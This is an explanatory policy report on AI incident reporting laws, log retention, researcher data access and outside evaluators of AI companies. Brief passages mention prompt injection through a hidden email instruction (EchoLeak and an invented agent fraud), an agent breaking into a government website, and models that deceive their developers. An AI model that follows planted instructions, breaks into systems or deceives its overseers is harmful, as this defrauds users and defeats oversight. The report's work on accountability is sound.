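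A separate duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2, 2026. But the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear which systems, if any, the duty can cover before December 2027.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to its system "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. After a death, suspecting a causal relationship is enough. This threshold is lower than the more-likely-than-not standard in a lawsuit, as it should be, because a report only starts an investigation.

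Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) also cover harm that AI causes indirectly. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes an example from the draft in which an AI system misreads a medical test and the harm occurs only after a doctor acts on the result. The provider would have to report this even though a person made the final decision. The provider does not have to estimate how much the AI contributed, which would be unrealistic within 15 days.

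Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For chatbots and agents that a company builds on its own model, the amendment lets the EU's AI Office order the company to retain data and documents. Some kinds of obstruction carry daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. The Office may order retention only to check compliance with the Act, so a family could not invoke this power in a lawsuit.

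The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025. An EU code of practice spells out what to report. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft under which companies would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". How much can be reconstructed depends on what the company chose to log.

American states have moved faster on reporting but have no comparable rule on logs. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and gives developers 72 hours.

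California and New York also differ in what triggers a report. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires one only when an incident has definitely taken place. In New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. A company that must report only incidents it is sure of has a reason not to investigate closely, and New York's wording reduces that incentive. It also lets developers report an incident and still argue that something else caused the harm.

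New York, however, requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The report does not have to include the log. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only anonymized totals, starting in 2028.

Neither state's law covers most of the disputed incidents. California's covers only catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries after a model's theft or a loss of control over it, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk. New York's amendments largely follow California's definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Talarico videos would not qualify, and the Medicare breach, which hurt nobody physically, probably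 would not either. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia, longer than any of these deadlines would have allowed if they had applied.

The EU rules leave similar gaps. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that their providers intend to influence how people vote, so it leaves out a general chatbot that propagandists misuse. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the reporting duty also doesn't cover flaws like EchoLeak unless they cause harm, although near misses are often the least harmful way to learn. EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that Ezell and colleagues analyzed, worked through a hidden instruction in an email, much as in the invented fraud. Microsoft fixed it after researchers found it.

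Companies may be more willing to report near misses to an organization that cannot punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine American industries and finds that systems rarely both teach lessons and hold companies accountable, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports. American aviation separates the two goals by having NASA run a voluntary reporting system, since NASA does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. AI would probably need a mandatory system as well as a voluntary one, because companies will not volunteer the reports they least want to write.

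### The case against keeping logs

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, as the lawsuits over suicides show, so keeping a complete log of those conversations can do harm. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered millions of people who had nothing to do with the case, including some who had deleted their chats, and it lasted until that September. A government could use such records to find dissidents or women seeking abortions.

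Redaction partly solves the privacy problem. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs, while the company keeps the full version for investigators. But attribution often depends on names, addresses and account numbers. Replacing each with a consistent code, such as A-17 in the invented log, preserves the pattern of who did what and lets a court order disclosure of the real name later. These codes do not disguise someone whose messages describe their life in detail.

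Stored logs are also a target for theft, since agents' logs may contain passwords and business secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a less obvious risk, that an attacker could provoke an incident at a rival to force confidential details into a report. They recommend that reports use only broad categories, each covering many companies, with no narrative text. Such reports protect companies but leave out detail, so investigators who need to know why an agent acted would still have to see the original log.

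Cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 5,000 tokens at each produces about 2 megabytes of text. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a common price for cloud storage, a million such runs would cost about $240 to keep for six months. If the agent also saved a half-megabyte screenshot at every step, the total would be about $6,000. Protecting the logs and paying people to read them would cost far more than storing them.

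The most promising compromise is to keep some log fields longer than others. A company might keep everything for 30 days, then delete the conversations and reasoning text but keep the model version, permissions, tool calls and time stamps for two years. Ezell and colleagues would also keep full logs longer where harm is more likely, for example when an agent has access to someone's bank account. A complaint, safety alert or court order would trigger a hold, which stops deletion for the affected accounts and is much less intrusive than preserving everyone's chats. But a hold can't recover deleted records, so the first period has to be longer than incidents usually take to be discovered.

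Deletion need not break the hash chain, if the software builds it from the fingerprints of the entries and not from their text. The company can then erase a conversation and keep its fingerprint. (It should add a random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint, and erase that too, or someone could guess a short message and check the guess.)

In the wholesaler's case, the complaint arrives on day 45, after the company has erased the email's text from the agent's log. The tool calls still show that the agent changed the bank details with the clerk's login. If the email is still in the company's mailbox and the random number has survived, investigators can compute the email's fingerprint and prove that it is the message the agent read. The company would therefore have to keep the random number with the fingerprint for anything that another record might later confirm, which leaves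 a little of the privacy risk.

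## Who may examine the records

A hash chain can prove that a company has not rewritten its log, but outsiders cannot use that proof unless the company opens the log or someone can force it to. Social media researchers once got much of their data by asking. They lost most of that access in 2023 and 2024, and the legal right the EU created in its place has so far produced very little. AI companies never gave outsiders comparable access, and none let evaluators work inside the company until two began to in late 2026.

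### How the platforms closed

Until 2023, academics could download up to 10 million posts a month for free through Twitter's API, the interface programs use to request a service's data. Twitter, now X, withdrew this access that year, and Meta closed CrowdTangle the next (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). CrowdTangle showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and journalists relied on it as much as academics did. Academics and nonprofits can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, but most newsrooms cannot.

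*Wired* reported in March 2023 that Twitter's cheapest new package for large customers cost $42,000 a month for 50 million posts. Eady and colleagues had collected 1.2 billion posts to study the Russian campaign of 2016. At that rate, collecting them would have taken 24 months and cost about $1 million.

Some of the remaining access is unreliable. Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don't succeed*, call TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". Small gaps matter more than they seem to when researchers are looking for coordination. Suppose an interface returns a random 70 percent of posts. An analyst looking for accounts that repost each other within minutes needs both posts in each pair, and will find only 49 percent of the pairs (0.7 × 0.7). For chains of three posts, the share falls to 34 percent.

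Researchers who collect data without a platform's consent risk a ban or a lawsuit. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used software to copy posts from the site for its reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech.

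Researchers also lost funding and staff under political pressure. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied influence operations, faced lawsuits and congressional subpoenas, and lost most of its staff in 2024. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began canceling grants for research on misinformation, saying such work could be used against Americans' protected speech. The concern had some basis, since some researchers had sent platforms lists of posts to review. But the cuts and closures also affected researchers who only wanted to measure who saw what content.

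### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data to study "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and minors. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to the data.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Posts and other material that any user can see | Records that only the company holds |
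| Who may apply | Researchers free of commercial interests, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at a recognized research organization |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is based, most often Ireland |
| Time limit | No fixed number of days | 80 working days, which the regulator can extend |

The non-public route matters most for attribution. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives exposure logs as an example of what researchers can request through this route. These logs record which posts the platform showed to each user, so researchers would no longer have to guess exposure from lists of followed accounts, as Eady and colleagues did.

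*Article 40 DSA*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for becoming a vetted researcher, someone a regulator has approved to receive non-public data. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They must also show that they need the requested data and time period, that the research concerns systemic risks in the EU, and that they will publish the results free of charge.

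A researcher applies through an EU website, either to the regulator in their own country, which gives an opinion and passes the application on, or directly to the regulator where the platform is based. If the platform's regulator is satisfied, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the delivery method and a date. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that handing the data over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets.

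A regulator can therefore refuse an application that fails any of the seven conditions, but a platform cannot refuse merely because it dislikes the research. Under Irish law, as set out in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009) and since amended for this purpose, a platform "shall provide access" once the regulator has issued its request. The law firm Matheson notes that a dispute may go to mediation, and that a platform which thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing may have to appeal quickly under the same law. Trade secrecy is the objection to watch, because a company could claim it for information such as the dates of the Facebook ranking changes that confused the 2020 feed experiments.

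These rules suit slow academic work better than an investigation. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, whereas Romania's judges annulled the election 12 days after the first round. An operation usually spans several platforms, and a researcher has to apply separately for each. Vetted researchers are not allowed to show the data to reviewers or reuse it for another project, so their results would be as hard for outsiders to check as those of the academics who worked with Meta in 2020.

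The conditions also exclude many of the people who attribute operations today. Graphika and Alethea, which examined the Talarico videos, sell their services and would have trouble showing that they are independent of commercial interests. Clemson's researchers could qualify, since applicants need not live in the EU. But they would struggle to present an American election as a systemic risk to Europe, so they probably could not use Article 40 to find out how many of the videos' viewers were in Texas.

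### What the requests have produced

Goanta and Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied on October 28, 2025, the day the EU's website opened. They and a colleague wanted TikTok's data on Romania's 2024 presidential election to measure how paid influencers and live streams had amplified candidates. They requested public posts that TikTok's research interface did not return and internal records, such as the posts users had reported. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work.

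On February 19, 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of the seven conditions. It found that the team had not proved they were researchers at a research organization, because their documents were not in an official language of Ireland. It also found that they had not given enough evidence of commercial independence and data security, justified the data and dates they requested, or adequately explained what they would publish. The two remaining conditions concern funding and purpose, so the regulator apparently accepted that TikTok's role in the election was a proper subject.

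The applicants blame themselves for much of this. They had treated the application like a bid for a research grant, but it is a legal procedure that a platform may later challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. Their account is fair, but the team had helped test the system and still failed on five counts, which is also evidence that its requirements are hard to meet. As a result, the best-placed attempt to measure paid promotion in Romania ended without any data.

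The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that researchers had submitted 49 applications by May 19, 2026. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026), a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, but that regulators were getting closer.

That had not changed by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, summarized in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). She said that regulators were going through several rounds of exchanges with applicants, and that the catalogs in which platforms must describe their data were still superficial. By contrast, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch,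 a German nonprofit, is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch itself announced only that it was requesting the data, so Weller's account is more likely to be right.

The public-data route has worked better, though unevenly. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin asks researchers to report what happened to their applications. Bruns (2026) reports in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* that, as of March 2026, X had rejected about three quarters of the applications in this survey and TikTok had approved about three quarters. Researchers who were rejected may be more likely to report, which could inflate the rejection rates, but that would not easily explain so large a difference between the two platforms. Approval did not guarantee good data, and researchers repeatedly found gaps when they compared the platforms' data with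 posts they had scraped.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found that X had delayed reviews, set tight quotas and tried to stop researchers from scraping. It held that a platform may not use prices to restrict research, turn people away because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. If these rules had applied in 2023, the $42,000 package could not have been the only way for European researchers to study public posts.

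These details became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee, which opposes the law, released the decision and presented it as proof of European censorship (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The release gave researchers their clearest guide yet to the access they can demand.

In mid-July the Commission approved X's plan to comply. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry it out, which means until January 2027. If X does not, the Commission could impose a larger fine, since Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the limit is 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

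### Whether a chatbot is covered

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that it is the first generative AI service in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier, which now has 28 members. The tier's duties, including those in Article 40, apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

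The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people use ChatGPT to chat with a model that may not search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, which would open it to researchers. The Commission has not decided whether it counts as one.

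If only ChatGPT's search function is covered, a vetted researcher could ask how often it cited a propaganda site to European users before an election, which NewsGuard's test of the Talarico claim could not measure. If the chat function is covered too, a researcher could also ask how often users describe suicidal thoughts and what ChatGPT replies. OpenAI could answer both questions with counts, which would protect users' privacy far better than handing over their conversations.

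### Evaluators inside AI companies

Article 40 was not written for questions about incidents that involve an AI agent or a model's training, and outsiders need the companies' consent to answer them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has worked under several kinds of agreement, which differ most in what METR may publish.

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Readers could not tell what the post would have contained without that approval requirement.

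Earlier in the year METR had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is a small improvement, but it matters a lot because readers know whether to worry about what is missing.

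In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. These evaluators, called embedded assessors, would check that the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that they can publish their findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive information. Its other evaluators, including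 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, see less and have narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine what happens inside a model. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

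Four specialists may understand more together than one generalist, but an agreed scope is a weakness when something unexpected happens. For example, an assessor that has agreed to examine a model's reasoning may have no right to see the server logs of an agent that broke into a government website. An assessor that had learned of the Medicare breach early would also have helped only if it had been free to tell Australia at once.

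### What METR was able to publish

METR's first large report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how redaction works in practice. It concerns how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, not an incident, but the same rules would govern an incident report. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which it said was "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

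METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore know how METR interpreted the evidence, but they cannot test whether another interpretation fits it better.

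Redactions can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator investigates whether a company's model caused some harm and finds six independent pieces of evidence. Three of them each triple the odds that it did, and the other three each cut the odds to a third, so together they leave the odds at 1 to 1. If the company removes the first three as trade secrets, the published evidence reduces the odds to 1 to 27, a probability of less than 4 percent. Readers' only sign of the problem would be the evaluator's own conclusion of 50 percent, which would seem inconsistent with the published evidence.

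The access has already exposed one discrepancy that nobody outside could have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement was accurate but left the wrong impression, and METR, which calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

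A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) doubted that METR could restrain Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties could be disqualifying under the rules for financial auditors.

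METR's November report partly answers the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic, since an evaluator anxious to please would be unlikely to draw attention to the redactions. The objection about authority is much harder to answer, because Anthropic chose METR, wrote the terms and can end the arrangement, and METR knows this whenever it decides how hard to press.

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it free use of their models. Accenture fits the standard less well, because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises the opposite problem, since Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

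Embedded assessors have much less authority than the bank supervisors they are compared to, though they can publish much more. American bank examiners are government employees. A bank can't expel them or withhold records from them, and it has to pay fees that fund their agency. But their examination reports are confidential.

### Boards that investigate accidents

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency separate from the aviation regulator, investigates every civil aviation accident. It can subpoena records and witnesses, and federal courts enforce its subpoenas, but it cannot impose fines. It publishes the factual evidence, a finding of probable cause, and recommendations, to which the transportation department must reply within 90 days.

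The board also does not assign blame. Under the international rules for air accidents, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. American law bars lawyers from using the board's conclusions in a suit for damages, though they can use the facts its investigators collect. Pilots, airlines and manufacturers therefore have less reason to conceal what happened. The rule could also suit chatbot cases, since a family could use the board's factual findings but would still have to prove fault in court.

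Aviation investigators hear the whole cockpit recording, but the board can release only a transcript of the relevant parts, not the audio. An AI board could treat confidential prompts the same way, reading all of them and publishing only those that explain the incident. The investigators would decide what to leave out, whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI the company decides.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board on this model in 2016. It would review important systems before their release, monitor them in use and analyze their failures. Britain has since adopted part of the idea for self-driving cars. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can demand evidence about incidents and whose purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. In the United States, Anthropic and other AI companies have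 made a weaker commitment by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not give auditors subpoena power.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2021 to study major computer intrusions, had no subpoena power. When it examined how Chinese hackers had stolen American officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft cooperated and eventually corrected a public explanation of the theft that it could not support. A less willing company could have refused to answer. The board also lacked protection from politics. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into phone companies.

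A board for AI could investigate a small number of incidents that may teach something new, as the NTSB does with car crashes. This is a response to one objection to such a board, that there are too many incidents. The NTSB has about 400 staff, and nobody could investigate every harmful conversation with a chatbot.

A more serious objection is that a government body that could demand chat logs or lists of accounts might use them against critics under the pretext of safety. Even the NTSB's independence has limits, since President Trump removed its vice chair in 2025. Congress could let the board demand records only after a defined incident, and require a court order for any that identify users. These limits would reduce the danger but slow the board down.

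Critics can also argue that investigators would depend on the companies they investigate. The NTSB relies on manufacturers, which join its investigations as "parties" because they know their aircraft best. Some of them are defendants in lawsuits over the same crash. AI investigators would depend on companies more, because few people outside those companies understand the most advanced models. A board could hire METR and Apollo, which have some of the necessary experience.

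An investigation board would suit some incidents much better than others. A board could have demanded OpenAI's logs and the Medicare portal's records and established whether the agent created one file or several. It would help less with an influence operation, which leaves no physical wreckage to examine and may be discovered late or never. The board could establish which accounts posted a video and how many people saw it, but not how many changed their minds because of it.

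The Medicare case was also international. In aviation, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation, and the countries that built and operated the aircraft have a right to take part. No such rule exists for AI, so Australia had to rely on what OpenAI, an American company, was willing to send.

### Four tests

How well an arrangement for examining records works depends on whether the examiners can compel a company to hand over evidence, whether they can see the raw data or just a summary, whether they can publish what they find, and who pays them.

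| Arrangement | Compel | See raw data | Publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40, public data | Yes, since the Commission can fine a platform that refuses | Only what any user can see, often with gaps | Yes | The researchers' funders |
| Article 40, vetted researchers | Yes, through a national regulator | Yes in law, but no request had succeeded by mid-September 2026 | Results must be public; the data stay private | The researchers' funders |
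| METR at Anthropic | No | Yes, much of what an employee sees | Yes, after redactions it may disclose | METR's donors |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No | Within an agreed scope | Yes, after redactions and possible delay | Donors for METR, investors for Goodfire |
| Bank examiners | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Banks, through compulsory fees |
| Air accident board | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it decides what to withhold | Taxpayers |

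Only the air accident board does well on all four, and no country has an equivalent for AI in general. Of the existing arrangements, METR's has produced the most, because Anthropic agreed to it and no regulator had to approve an application. Access under Article 40 is more secure because it is a legal right that a platform can't withdraw after an embarrassing finding, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI could withdraw its invitation.

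Companies with something to hide are the least likely to cooperate, so the power to compel evidence matters most with them. The first companies to invite evaluators are probably not the ones that most need evaluating. A voluntary scheme will therefore look more successful than it would if every company had to take part.

Lawmakers could improve the embedded model without creating a new board. They could require the largest AI companies to accept an evaluator, forbid them to dismiss one without a regulator's consent, and let a neutral referee read disputed passages and decide whether the secrecy is justified. Judges already do this when they inspect confidential documents in private. Such a referee could have considered whether Anthropic needed to remove most of METR's best evidence or could have published it in rounded form.

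Money is the easiest of the four problems to solve. Platforms already pay the Commission an annual fee for supervision under the Digital Services Act, and banks pay for their examiners. AI companies could pay a similar compulsory fee into a fund that assigns the evaluators. A company that disliked a report would still have to pay and would have no say in choosing the next evaluator.
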